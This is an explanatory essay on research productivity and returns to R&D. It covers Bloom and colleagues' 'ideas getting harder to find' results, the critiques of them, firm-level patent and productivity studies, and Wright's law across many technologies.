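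In their 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues also suggest that the chip industry kept expanding because computing is useful in almost every other industry, so demand for better chips justified a huge and sustained rise in research. With that much research, the industry moved quickly through the easier improvements.

### New products and the whole economy

Studies of single technologies could mislead if progress comes mainly from replacing those technologies. Steam power, and later electric power, may each get harder to improve while the economy as a whole keeps finding new technologies as easily as before. Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide calculation is meant to account for this, because their 2017 draft counts any research that raises TFP, including research that opens a new field.

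Research productivity also fell in the economy as a whole, by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research input rose by a factor of 23 over the same period, which accounts for most of the fall, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of slightly less than two. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.7, entirely because research input rose.

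An economy-wide figure is an average over very different industries. Baily (2023), in *Lessons from a Career in Productivity Research*, finds that a few industries contribute a lot to overall growth, and that high-tech manufacturing has contributed heavily to American TFP. The ratio of about one third could combine a few fields with high returns and many with very low ones. It would be a poor guide to any single technology, including AI.

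The boundary problem also arises between countries, since American companies use ideas from abroad. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by a similar or larger amount when they used broader measures of research. The number of researchers in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, rose 3.4-fold after 1981. With China and Russia included, the number rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015.

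### Where 1/β and the direct ratio part

For chips, the direct ratio and 1/β agree because the study assumes constant growth. For the whole economy, TFP growth slowed, so the direct ratio is too high, at 0.38 compared with 0.32 for 1/β. Research input grew 4.3% a year while the TFP growth rate fell by about 0.8% a year, so research productivity fell 5.1% a year. Dividing that decline by average TFP growth of about 1.65% gives a β of 3.1.

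*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the lower estimate and calculates that 4% yearly growth in researchers sustains TFP growth of 1.25% a year, noticeably less than the average since 1930. Other choices can matter as much as the slowdown. Erdil and colleagues found a direct ratio of 0.27 for American TFP from 1948 to 2014.

The two calculations give very different results for cotton. If research includes crop protection, research input rose only 1.7-fold in forty years, while the growth rate of cotton yields almost tripled. Research productivity therefore rose, which makes β about −1. Taken at face value, a negative β means cotton gets easier to improve as yields rise. The direct ratio, however, is about 1, because yields and research both grew about 1.3% a year on average.

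I would be a mistake to extrapolate from either figure.

Weather, pests or farming methods, which the appendix lists among the influences on yields, could cause this kind of change in the growth rate. When only seed research counts as input, the input for the same harvests rose 10.6-fold and β is 2.5. The sign of the cotton result therefore depends on whether the input includes pesticide research.

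### Why the medical cases have no β

Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in two ways. One is the number of new molecular entities (drugs with a new active compound) that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Drug companies' research input grew 6.0% a year between 1970 and 2015, a nearly 15-fold increase. The study found that approvals per unit of research had fallen to an eleventh of their initial level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth by 2014. Bloom and colleagues caution that a simple count gives minor and major drugs equal weight, and that only two or three approvals a year become commercial successes.

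The other measure is years of life saved. Bloom and colleagues estimate it for each disease by multiplying the share of deaths the disease causes by people's remaining life expectancy and by the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. They had no spending figures for individual diseases, so they counted scientific publications about each one, first all of them and then only those on clinical trials.

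| Disease | Rise in publications | Fall in years saved per publication | Rise in trial publications | Fall in years saved per trial publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

For all cancers, research productivity fell overall, either slightly or nearly fivefold depending on which publications are counted. It rose until the mid-1980s and declined afterwards. Publications are a weak measure of research effort, because scientists may write more papers without doing more research. Death rates can also fall for reasons outside medicine, such as less smoking.

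None of these cases has a β because β describes how a technology's percentage growth changes as its level doubles. Drug approvals are a yearly flow and have no level. Life expectancy has one, but it rises by roughly the same number of years each decade and has not doubled in the United States since 1900. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured the years gained and left β blank.

The number of drugs approved each year grew about 2.5% a year and research grew 6.0%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.4. This ratio is not directly comparable with the one for chips, because it compares research with the pace of discovery, while the chip ratio compares research with the accumulated result.

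### How firm is the chip result?

The ratio for chips depends on which companies' research is counted and how much of it. Bloom and colleagues measured research input in several ways, and each ratio below is the 35% growth in chip density divided by the growth in one of those measures.

| Chip research counted | Rise in input, 1971–2014 | Returns ratio for density |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: each company's spending times its semiconductor patent share | 8-fold | 7.3 |
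| Narrow, with less weight on conglomerates | 11-fold | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 2.6 |

An earlier draft by Bloom and colleagues put the rise at 75-fold, which would give a ratio of 3.5. The blog Nintil points out that Intel dominates the results and suggests that some companies may have become worse at research, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. Intel started small and took over a growing share of the industry's work, so its growth exaggerates that of the field. Even so, the ratio for Intel alone is well above 1.

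Semiconductor TFP gives lower ratios. Research productivity on this measure fell between 5-fold and 13-fold, depending on how broadly the study counts research and whether it includes equipment makers. There is a good case for including them, because Pillai models progress in microprocessors as the result of chipmakers repeatedly adopting better equipment from their suppliers. The broad count with equipment research included gives a 6.1% annual fall in research productivity. With TFP growing 15% a year, the ratio is about 2.5.

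Graduate pay may also rise more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant ability, because the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. The study would then overstate the growth in research. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculations with wages growing one percentage point faster, and again with GDP per person in place of wages. For chips, β stayed at 0.2 after rounding, and the ratio rose to about 6. For the economy, β fell to 2.5 or 2.6. In every case, β stayed on the same side of 1.

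The choice of λ affects the ratio λ/β even less. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 cuts β for chips from 0.19 to about 0.15, but the ratio stays at 5.1. For corn with seed research only, the same change cuts β from 7.2 to about 5.8 and the ratio from 0.14 to 0.13. Bloom and colleagues kept λ at 1 partly because economists do not agree on its value.

The assumption of constant 35% growth up to 2014 is a more serious limitation. Pillai had already studied why microprocessors improved faster between 1990 and 2000 and more slowly afterwards. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, used indexes of price, cost and quality, which can reveal changes that transistor counts miss. No study since 2020 appears to have repeated the returns calculation for chips with newer data on both progress and research spending, so the figure near 5 describes the years before 2015.

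A hypothetical slowdown shows roughly how much the figure could have changed. If the doubling time of density had lengthened from two years to three over a decade, while research kept growing 6.8% a year, average growth would be about 29% and the direct ratio would still be 4.3. But because the growth rate would be shrinking by 4% a year, β would be about 0.38 and 1/β only 2.6. Returns would be much worse, though still well above 1.

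### Objections to the study

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues first object to how the study defines an idea. Bloom and colleagues define chip ideas as percentage improvements and medical ideas as added years of life. Chip research productivity rose about 64,000-fold if ideas are counted as added transistors instead. Medical research productivity would have risen 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006 if each idea counted for less, on a logarithmic scale, as life expectancy rose. Guzey and colleagues argue that the study's results depend only on the number of researchers because it fits the definition of an idea to the historical trend.

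The critics are right about research productivity for chips, but their criticism applies less to the returns ratio, which does depend on how fast chips improved. Bloom and colleagues had also conceded in 2017 that they had chosen their definition for convenience, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

Returns to crop research are low whether progress is measured in percentages or in bushels. Guzey and colleagues point out that yields grew in a straight line, by about the same number of bushels each year, and an OECD essay notes that many people do not accept exponential progress as the standard. But if corn gained the same number of bushels each year while seed research grew 23-fold, each researcher's contribution in bushels also fell about 23-fold. In Jones's law with λ = 1, straight-line growth combined with rising research always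 requires β to be greater than 1.

Guzey and colleagues dispute the 18-fold rise in research input by correcting it in steps. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise to 8-fold. They then suppose that half of semiconductor research now concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a 4-fold rise. If the best engineers have moved to software and the average chip researcher produces a quarter as many ideas, the rise disappears. If ageing companies have also become half as effective, the effective research input has fallen by half. They call this a hypothetical exercise and think it very unlikely that the required number of researchers stayed constant.

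These corrections weaken the claim that chips became harder to improve, but they all raise the returns ratio. If research rose 4-fold, the ratio is about 11 instead of 5, and if research didn't rise, the ratio has no finite value. Anyone using the chip data to argue that returns exceeded 1 can therefore accept all the corrections. There are also different reasons to doubt individual corrections. Bloom and colleagues note that dividing research spending by wages already gives some weight to talent, because abler researchers usually earn more. Slower decisions at large companies are arguably part of what a research budget pays for.

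The objection to using total factor productivity (TFP) to measure technology is stronger. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, although the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Guzey and colleagues think it absurd to conclude from such figures that technology got worse. TFP also changes with recessions and with how well an economy allocates its workers and capital, and it largely misses free products such as Wikipedia.

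Bloom and colleagues had considered errors in measuring growth before the essay appeared. In the study's cases, research input typically doubles every ten to fifteen years. They argue that for research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate of output would have to double just as often, and nobody has observed anything like that. Missing the same amount of growth every year would not change the trend. Similarly, they argue that unmeasured inputs, such as ideas from other fields, would hide constant research productivity only if they grew more slowly than measured research.

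This supports the finding that research productivity fell, but not the value of β. If true technological progress in the economy had always been twice as fast as measured TFP growth, research productivity would still have fallen 5.1% a year, but β would be 1.55 instead of 3.1, and the ratio would double to about 0.65. Progress would have to average 5.1% a year, three times the measured rate, for the ratio to reach 1. That would be a large measurement error, but Guzey and colleagues' examples make it hard to say how large the actual error is.

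*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) uses agricultural data to raise a different problem. The study it criticizes mostly compares productivity growth with research done at about the same time. Alston and Pardey argue that research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years but also wears out. For example, new pests can defeat an old crop variety, so some plant breeding only keeps yields from falling. Growth rates then understate what research achieved, because they leave out the losses it prevented. This could make the ratios for crops too low, but transistor designs face no comparable threat.

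The choice of cases may also bias the comparison. Bloom and colleagues considered solar panels, the cost of reading a human genome, aircraft speed and the internal combustion engine, but could not measure the research behind them. The technologies that remain have long records of both spending and results. Young fields, where returns might be higher and research is spread over many small groups, are the least likely to have such records.

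## Company records: are ideas harder to find, or growth?

Company accounts cover thousands of firms in most industries, so they avoid the industry studies' bias towards technologies with long records. They also measure output as sales, whichever technology a firm works on, so they still capture the result when a company abandons its old product and invents a new one.

Company records measure output only roughly. No unit of technical progress applies to both a drug maker and a car maker, so Bloom and colleagues used growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker. Clancy calls these measures crude but plausibly linked to innovation. They also respond to many things besides research. In Clancy's example, a firm that enters a larger market may earn more with the same technology.

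### Companies in the United States, Germany and China

Bloom and colleagues compared each listed American company with itself across decades, dividing its average growth by its research input. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the analysis for Germany and China with the same sample rules. A company had to appear at least three times in a decade. The rules excluded the crisis years 2008 and 2009, and any decade in which a company's output shrank, on the assumption that something other than research had caused the fall.

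Bloom and colleagues reported in their working paper that research productivity fell in more than 85% of the American companies, by about 10% a year on average. The fall was between roughly 4% and 14% a year depending on the output measure, and β was between about 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the returns ratio is between 0.5 and 1, higher than the one third for the whole economy and far below the 5 for chip density.

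The sample probably makes the decline look steeper than it was. Companies tend to go public while young and growing fast, and their percentage growth slows as they get bigger. Measured research productivity then falls even if research in their field has not become harder. Leaving out decades of shrinking output also removes many of the companies whose research failed.

The German data come from a survey of 64,902 mostly small firms between 1992 and 2017. Participation was voluntary, and only 1,121 firms answered for long enough to compare sales across two decades. The Chinese data cover 3,947 listed companies between 2001 and 2019, of which 516 qualified.

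| Output measure | Companies | Growth of research input per year | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: sales | 1,121 | 3.8% | −7.8% |
| Germany: employment | 1,317 | 2.8% | −7.0% |
| Germany: sales per worker | 966 | 1.5% | −2.4% |
| Germany: sales of new products | 230 | 4.9% | −3.7% |
| China: sales | 516 | 21.4% | −27.3% |
| China: employment | 332 | 24.0% | −15.4% |
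| China: sales per worker | 480 | 21.0% | −23.1% |
| China: market value | 601 | 21.2% | −29.3% |

The sum of the last two columns is roughly the change in the growth rate of output. For German sales the sum is −4%, so about half of the fall in research productivity came from slower sales growth and the rest from extra research. For sales of new products, the measure closest to innovation, the sum is slightly positive, so growth sped up a little. Research productivity fell there only because research input rose faster than the growth rate did.

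The Chinese figures are hard to interpret. Only 40% of the listed companies did any research and development (R&D) in the first decade, compared with 91% in the second. Companies had been growing quickly through investment and imitation, and dividing that growth by a tiny research input gives a very high starting value. Between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019 the decline was 7.3% a year, much closer to the German and American figures. Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating the faster decline.

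Their later OECD essay, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, discusses how sales growth can misrepresent research productivity. A company may grow by taking customers from its competitors, which makes its research look more productive than it is for the industry. It may also grow by using knowledge that others paid for. If less of this knowledge now passes between companies, measured research productivity falls even if each company's researchers are as good as ever.

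### From research to patents, and from patents to growth

Sales growth per researcher depends on how easily researchers find ideas and how well companies turn those ideas into growth. In their method, Bloom and colleagues attribute any change in this ratio to how easily researchers find ideas.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues measured the steps separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), using patents to represent ideas. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of private American employers from 1977 to 2021 and to government surveys of R&D spending. Since patents vary greatly in importance, they also counted citations from other companies' patents, as well as "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

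Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose about 1.5-fold between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s. Among listed companies alone, patents per dollar fell. Those companies' share of all domestic patents also dropped, from 63% to 55%, so earlier studies based on stock-market data missed a growing part of American invention. Citations and breakthroughs per dollar were higher at the end of the period than at the start, both overall and among listed companies, although breakthroughs per dollar had peaked during the personal computer and internet boom.

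Patents also became more responsive to a company's own R&D budget. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in a company's R&D went with about 2.5% more patents. By 2012–2016, it went with nearly 5% more (the elasticity rose from 0.26 to 0.48). These estimates don't prove that the money produced the patents, since a promising discovery can lead a company both to spend more and to patent more. The elasticity is also closer to a company-level version of λ than to β, so it doesn't show how quickly the work gets harder.

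Another test is whether companies patent less over time for a given amount of research input. Fort and colleagues paired patent measures with input measures in 18 ways and found a significant steady decline in only two. But one of those two is the most obvious pairing, patents granted and R&D spending, where total patents grew much more slowly than spending alone would predict. The evidence that ideas have become no harder to find is therefore good but not uniform.

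Fort and colleagues studied the step from ideas to growth by comparing companies' patent stocks with their sales per worker over five-year periods. When a company's patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. So the link between a company's own patents and its growth did not weaken.

The decline in sales growth came mostly from factors other than patents. From 2002 to 2007, patent growth added 3 percentage points to patenting companies' sales growth, and factors other than patents and employment added 8. In each of the next two five-year periods, patent growth added 2 points, but those other factors subtracted 3 points in the first and 1 in the second.

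Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large firms have become better at keeping rivals out, but they haven't tested this explanation. Their data also leave out sales from foreign sites, which matters for companies that design products in the United States and make them abroad.

### One company, two verdicts

Suppose a company doubles its research staff over twenty years. Its annual patent count also doubles over that period, and its sales grow 2% a year throughout.

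| | Start | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 200 |
| Patents per year | 50 | 100 |
| Patents per researcher per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sales growth per year | 2% | 2% |
| Sales growth per 100 researchers | 2 points | 1 point |

Research at the company looks as productive as ever if we count patents, but half as productive if we count sales growth. The returns ratio also depends on the measure. If the company has been expanding at this pace for a long time, its accumulated patents double each time its staff doubles, so the ratio is 1. Its sales rise by about half in that time, or 0.57 doublings, so the ratio for sales is 0.57.

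The patent ratio is only 1 because a constant number of patents per researcher means β = 1 in Jones's law. Each idea can be as easy to find as before even though steady *percentage* growth requires more and more researchers. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to.

A rough calculation from Fort and colleagues' totals gives a similar gap. R&D spending rose 2.9-fold and patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold, so the yearly number of patents rose about 4.3-fold, or 1.4 doublings for each doubling of spending. Patenting companies' sales grew about 1.75% a year while their R&D spending grew about 3%, which is just under 0.6 doublings of sales for each doubling of spending. That figure may be slightly too high, because the economic census began to cover finance in 1992 and sales appeared to jump.

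### Have returns to R&D risen?

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) related R&D directly to productivity, without using patents. They compared plants in the same industry whose parent companies spent different amounts on R&D, using Census records of American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 with about 670,000 yearly observations of individual plants.

In the years up to 1991, a company with twice the R&D had plants with about 0.7% higher TFP the following year. In 2008–2018 the difference was about 1.3%, as the elasticity rose from 0.010 to 0.019. Ando and colleagues got nearly the same figures when they used only the variation in R&D that tax credits could explain, which makes it less likely that the link arose just because successful companies spent more on R&D. Both elasticities are tiny compared with the ratio of one third for the whole economy, but they exclude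 most of what a company gains from other people's research.

Ando and colleagues also calculated the gross return, meaning the extra yearly revenue from one more dollar of accumulated R&D. It rose from 8.8 cents to 23.5 cents, assuming that 15% of accumulated R&D becomes obsolete each year.

The rise in returns is puzzling, because companies should spend more on R&D when returns are high, until the return falls back to the cost. Rising costs don't explain it, since research prices had hardly changed relative to other prices, tax treatment had become more generous and interest rates had fallen. Ando and colleagues conclude by elimination that R&D was losing its value faster as rivals replaced each other's products. Their example is VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program that had more than 18 rivals within a few years and lost the market to Lotus after 1983.

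Ando and colleagues estimated how quickly research becomes obsolete from how much companies cut their R&D when rivals spent more, and found that the rate rose from about 12% to 32% a year. A company with a constant R&D budget eventually holds about eight years' worth of useful research at the lower rate and about three years' worth at the higher one. In a July 2025 version of the paper, they argue that this slower accumulation reduces how much R&D contributes to productivity growth, even though each dollar has become more effective.

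They suggest that rising obsolescence may have cancelled the gain and left net returns unchanged, but their numbers don't fit this well. The returns of 8.8 and 23.5 cents both assume 15% obsolescence. With the rate they estimated for each period, the gross return would rise from about 8 cents to about 50, while obsolescence rose by only 19 points. Either something else also raised returns, or the estimates are too imprecise to subtract obsolescence from the gross return.

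Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same sector. TFP growth in American manufacturing fell from about 1.3% a year in 1987–2007 to nearly zero in 2010–2022, although R&D rose relative to both output and employment. Lashkari and Pearce divided the years into four-year periods and estimated how strongly an industry's R&D in one period affected its productivity in the next. Including the years after 2006, which were too few for a separate estimate, made the estimated effect a third to a half smaller.

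Both results could be right. Ando and colleagues measure how far R&D puts a company ahead of others in its industry. Lashkari and Pearce's main estimates are for whole industries, where one company's gain at another's expense cancels out. If companies now use more of their R&D to overtake rivals, each company's reward can rise while the industry gains less. The decline in Lashkari and Pearce's company-level estimates shrinks once they remove changes that affected all companies at once, which fits this explanation. Ando and colleagues also measure output by inflation-adjusted revenue, so a company that can charge higher prices may look more productive than it is.

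The industry estimates are more relevant to the returns ratio because the question is how much the technology improves, not who profits from it. They suggest that returns are falling. But they can't show whether research itself became harder or whether, as Lashkari and Pearce acknowledge, companies moved to harder problems or to work that productivity statistics miss.

### Comparing technologies when markets differ

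A technology's ratio may be low mainly because of what happens after the invention, rather than because of the research. Transistor density is a property of the chip and doesn't depend on how many people buy it. But crop yields depend partly on which seeds farmers plant, and TFP depends on how well whole markets work. These factors may explain some of the gap between chips and the other cases.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes a hypothetical in which plant breeders keep producing better seeds, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or think they're risky. Yields would stagnate even though the research was succeeding. This could lower the ratio for corn, but only if adoption kept getting slower. If farmers always plant new seeds ten years late, yields still grow as fast as the seeds improve. Nobody in this debate has shown that adoption slowed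 enough to explain four decades of falling research productivity in crops.

The evidence about competition between companies is better. An industry's productivity is an average that gives large companies more weight, so it can stagnate while the best companies improve but stay small. The Asterisk essay cites work by Decker and colleagues, who found that the average company's productivity grew as fast as before while less productive companies gained market share. Lashkari and Pearce similarly found that the most productive manufacturers kept improving after 2007 but were too small to raise overall productivity. This is evidence against the view that the most productive companies have run out of ideas, though ranking companies by current productivity partly selects those having a lucky few years. The largest companies slowed down along with the rest.

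Rivalry may be one reason productive companies stay small. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *Is R&D rivalry slowing the growth of productive firms?*, find that companies expand less after a productivity gain when rivals are more likely to make their products obsolete. They attribute most of the 1997–2018 decline in the movement of jobs between companies to growing rivalry.

When competitors copy an invention quickly, the inventor sells less, which lowers a ratio based on its sales, but more factories use the improvement, which raises a ratio based on the industry's TFP. The choice of output measure could therefore determine whether a technology with strong patents has a higher or lower ratio than one that is easy to copy.

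*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Fort's co-author Nathan Goldschlag works, applies the dispute to AI. A huge supply of AI researchers is the obvious remedy if lower gains per researcher are the main constraint on productivity growth, but it would do less for the economy if the constraint lies in markets. Markets matter less for research on AI itself, because a laboratory can use a more efficient model in its own work without selling it. Ratios based on company sales are therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI software gets harder to improve.

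### Computing and software companies

None of the main results in these studies gives a returns ratio for computing or software companies alone. Ando and colleagues come closest, finding that R&D had about twice the effect on productivity in digital-intensive industries (an elasticity of 0.013) as in other industries (0.006). But they define digital-intensive industries as manufacturing industries with above-median computer investment per worker, which can include industries that make something other than computers and excludes software publishers. Lashkari and Pearce separate computer and electronics makers when they measure productivity growth but not when they estimate the effect of R&D.

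Fort and colleagues include software companies in their data and report patents by sector, but their main estimates of the return to R&D pool all sectors. The information sector, which contains software, telecommunications and data processing, produced 37% of breakthrough patents in the 2010s. Manufacturers' share fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, so the studies that cover only manufacturing leave out most of the recent breakthroughs.

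## Cost and performance records across many technologies

Few technologies have usable records of the research behind them, but many more have yearly records of unit cost and production. Researchers have collected these figures for memory chips, solar modules, industrial chemicals, beer and dozens of other products. They measure output as falling cost or rising performance, and usually measure input as cumulative production, the total amount manufactured so far.

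### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Wright's law applies the same rule to other products:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w)

The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 20% as a typical value, so the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th. To get the exponent w from a learning rate, set 2^(−w) equal to the fraction of the cost that remains:

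2^(−w) = 0.8, so w = 0.32

The exponent is the number of times cost halves for each doubling of cumulative production. At an exponent of 0.32, cumulative production has to double about three times to halve the cost. A learning rate of 10% gives an exponent of 0.15, a rate of 30% gives 0.51, and it takes a rate of 50% to reach 1.

Wright's law has the same form as the long-run result from Jones's law, in which performance rises with cumulative research to the power 1/β. The two exponents are equal if each unit produced comes with a fixed amount of research. For most products, nobody has checked whether this is true.

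### Sahal's result

In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that Wright's law follows automatically whenever cost and cumulative production both change at steady rates. Suppose that cost falls at rate m and cumulative production x grows at rate g:

cost = c₀ × e^(−mt)

x = x₀ × e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(x/x₀) ÷ g. Putting this into the first gives

cost = c₀ × (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. The exponent is one growth rate divided by another, so it is an output-to-input ratio like the returns ratio, with production as the input. For example, the price of solar modules fell 12.1% a year in log points while cumulative production grew 31.8%, which gives a ratio of 0.38 and a learning rate of 23%.

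The algebra holds regardless of why the cost fell. If discoveries elsewhere lowered an industry's costs while its sales happened to grow steadily, its records would still fit Wright's law.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues checked Sahal's result on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They estimated w directly for each technology and compared it with m/g. The two were close because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

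Nagy and colleagues also used the records to test six formulas, fitting each to the data up to some past year and measuring the error in its forecasts of later costs. Wright's law forecast best, but a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls at a constant rate over time, did nearly as well. A formula based on each year's production instead of the cumulative total did only slightly worse over short periods, so some of the apparent learning may be economies of scale. They dropped a formula that combined cumulative production with time because it fitted past data well but forecast badly.

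### How fast different technologies improved

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compared yearly cost changes for 66 technologies and found statistically significant improvement in 53. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by 84 log points a year. The 13 technologies without significant improvement included crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and corn.

Cost trends vary widely among energy sources. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive after the first plants opened in the 1950s. In 2013 dollars, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013.

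These prices reflect more than changes in technology. Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity cleaner and safer raised the price of coal and nuclear power without making either technology worse. Scarcity can also affect the price of anything extracted from the ground.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) added production figures for 51 of the technologies, so a ratio can be calculated for each. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives performance records but no production figures. The table combines the three datasets. Growth rates are in log points, so a price listed as falling 50% a year halves about every 17 months.

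| Technology and measure | Improvement per year | Growth of cumulative production per year | Cost halvings per production doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, cost | 50% | 58% | 0.85 |
| DRAM memory chips, cost | 45% | 63% | 0.68 |
| Hard disks, cost | 59% | 61% | 0.91 |
| Optical data transmission, capacity × distance per dollar | 65% | – | – |
| Wireless data transmission, speed | 50% | – | – |
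| Solar modules, cost | 12% | 32% | 0.38 |
| Wind turbines, cost | 4% | 36% | 0.07 |
| Batteries, energy stored per kilogram | 7% | – | – |
| Ethylene, cost | 6% | 11% | 0.53 |
| PVC plastic, cost | 6% | 14% | 0.41 |
| Combustion engines, power per kilogram | 6% | – | – |
| Electric motors, power per kilogram | 3% | – | – |
| Coal, price | About 0 | – | – |

Computing and data transmission improved several times faster than anything else in the table, but their lead is much smaller when measured by the ratio in the last column. Transistors improved eight times as fast as ethylene, but their ratio is only 1.6 times as high because transistor production also grew five times as fast. Laser diodes have a ratio of 0.27, about half that of ethylene, because their production grew 82% a year while their cost fell 29% a year.

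The median ratio for all 51 technologies is 0.6, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 34%. Seven technologies, none of them in computing, have a ratio above 1. Two of these are cars, at 2.8, and milk, at 2.6, though for both Lafond and colleagues used data on performance instead of cost.

Milk's ratio is high mostly because its denominator is small. Farms were producing milk long before the record began, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate earlier production. They assumed that it had always grown at its recorded rate. For a product that grows 1% a year, this adds a hundred years' worth of output at the start. Cumulative production then grows by only about 1% a year too, so even slow improvement gives a high ratio. Milk improved less than fivefold in 78 years, while the cost of a transistor fell roughly a hundred-million-fold in 38, so milk's high ratio doesn't show that it was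 the more promising field for investment.

### Why these ratios do not compare with research ratios

Transistors show how much the choice of input matters. Their cost fell 50% a year. Dividing this by the 58% yearly growth of cumulative production gives 0.85, but dividing it by the 6.8% yearly growth of chip research gives about 7. The results differ only because chipmakers expanded production far faster than research, so research per transistor fell about 40% a year.

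A low ratio in the table therefore doesn't show that research on a technology had poor returns. The 0.07 for wind turbines means cost fell little while production grew 36% a year. If research on turbines grew 2% a year, its returns ratio would be nearly 2. If research grew as fast as production, the ratio would be about 0.1. We can't tell from the production records which is closer to the truth.

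For the same reason, it would be wrong to compare the 0.38 for solar modules with the research-based ratios for crops, even though some of those ratios are close to 0.38.

In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2016), Magee, Basnet and colleagues tried inputs other than production for 28 technologies. Patents are the most interesting of these inputs because they are closer to research. In a 2014 working paper of the same title, Magee and colleagues reported that the exponent depended on which input they used, but the yearly rate of improvement did not. All 28 technologies closely fitted an exponential trend over time, but fewer than half fitted a power law in patents equally well. In some fields, performance grew exponentially even though the number of patents did not.

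The last result would be surprising if taken literally, because in Jones's law, steady exponential progress without exponentially growing research means that improvement is not getting harder (β = 0). It seems more likely that patents are a poor measure of research effort in those fields. A patent count misses unpatented work and ideas borrowed from other fields, and companies' willingness to patent changes over time.

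### Does production cause the improvement?

A natural explanation for Wright's law is that people get better at making things by making them. If that is the main reason costs fall, a government can make solar power cheaper by paying for more panels, but if costs would have fallen anyway, the spending doesn't make them fall any faster.

The causation could also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose discoveries in another industry cut a product's cost by 10% a year. Each 1% cut in price raises sales by 2%, and rising incomes add another 5% a year, so sales grow 25% a year. The ratio calculated from these figures would be 0.4 and the learning rate 24%, although the manufacturers learned nothing from production. Growing sales may also persuade companies to spend more on research, in which case production lowers costs only indirectly. Jamasb (2007)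 found for energy technologies that simple learning curves overstate the effect of production, especially when the technology is new.

The obvious way to test Wright's law against Moore's law is to find products whose production suddenly sped up or slowed down. Under Wright's law the rate of cost reduction should change too, while under Moore's law it should stay the same. Nagy and colleagues could not run this test because their database has too few such cases. Lafond and colleagues similarly wrote four years later that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal relationship is not.

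Researchers also disagree about which law holds up better over long periods. Nagy and colleagues favour Wright's, partly because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over very long periods, which Moore's law cannot explain because it assumes a constant rate of improvement. Magee and colleagues favour Moore's for long-term progress that passes through many designs, and think Wright's may suit a single design made in one factory. This would fit the law's origin, since *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright studied improvements in manufacturing a fixed design and did not consider new designs.

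### Which technologies have records

Successful products are overrepresented in all these datasets. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from published studies of learning curves, and warn of a strong sample bias. They also began with the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond had found to be improving, which excluded coal and nuclear power. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production. A product that never became cheap enough to sell is unlikely to have such a record. Chemicals are also overrepresented, because many of the series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

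Singh and Triulzi (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to avoid this problem by sorting 97% of American patents into 1,757 technologies. They estimated how fast each technology improves from its patents' positions in the citation network, with more central patents giving a higher estimate. The estimates ranged from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. For the version published in 2021, MIT News reported a range of 2% to 216%, with more than 80% of technologies improving by less than 25% a year.

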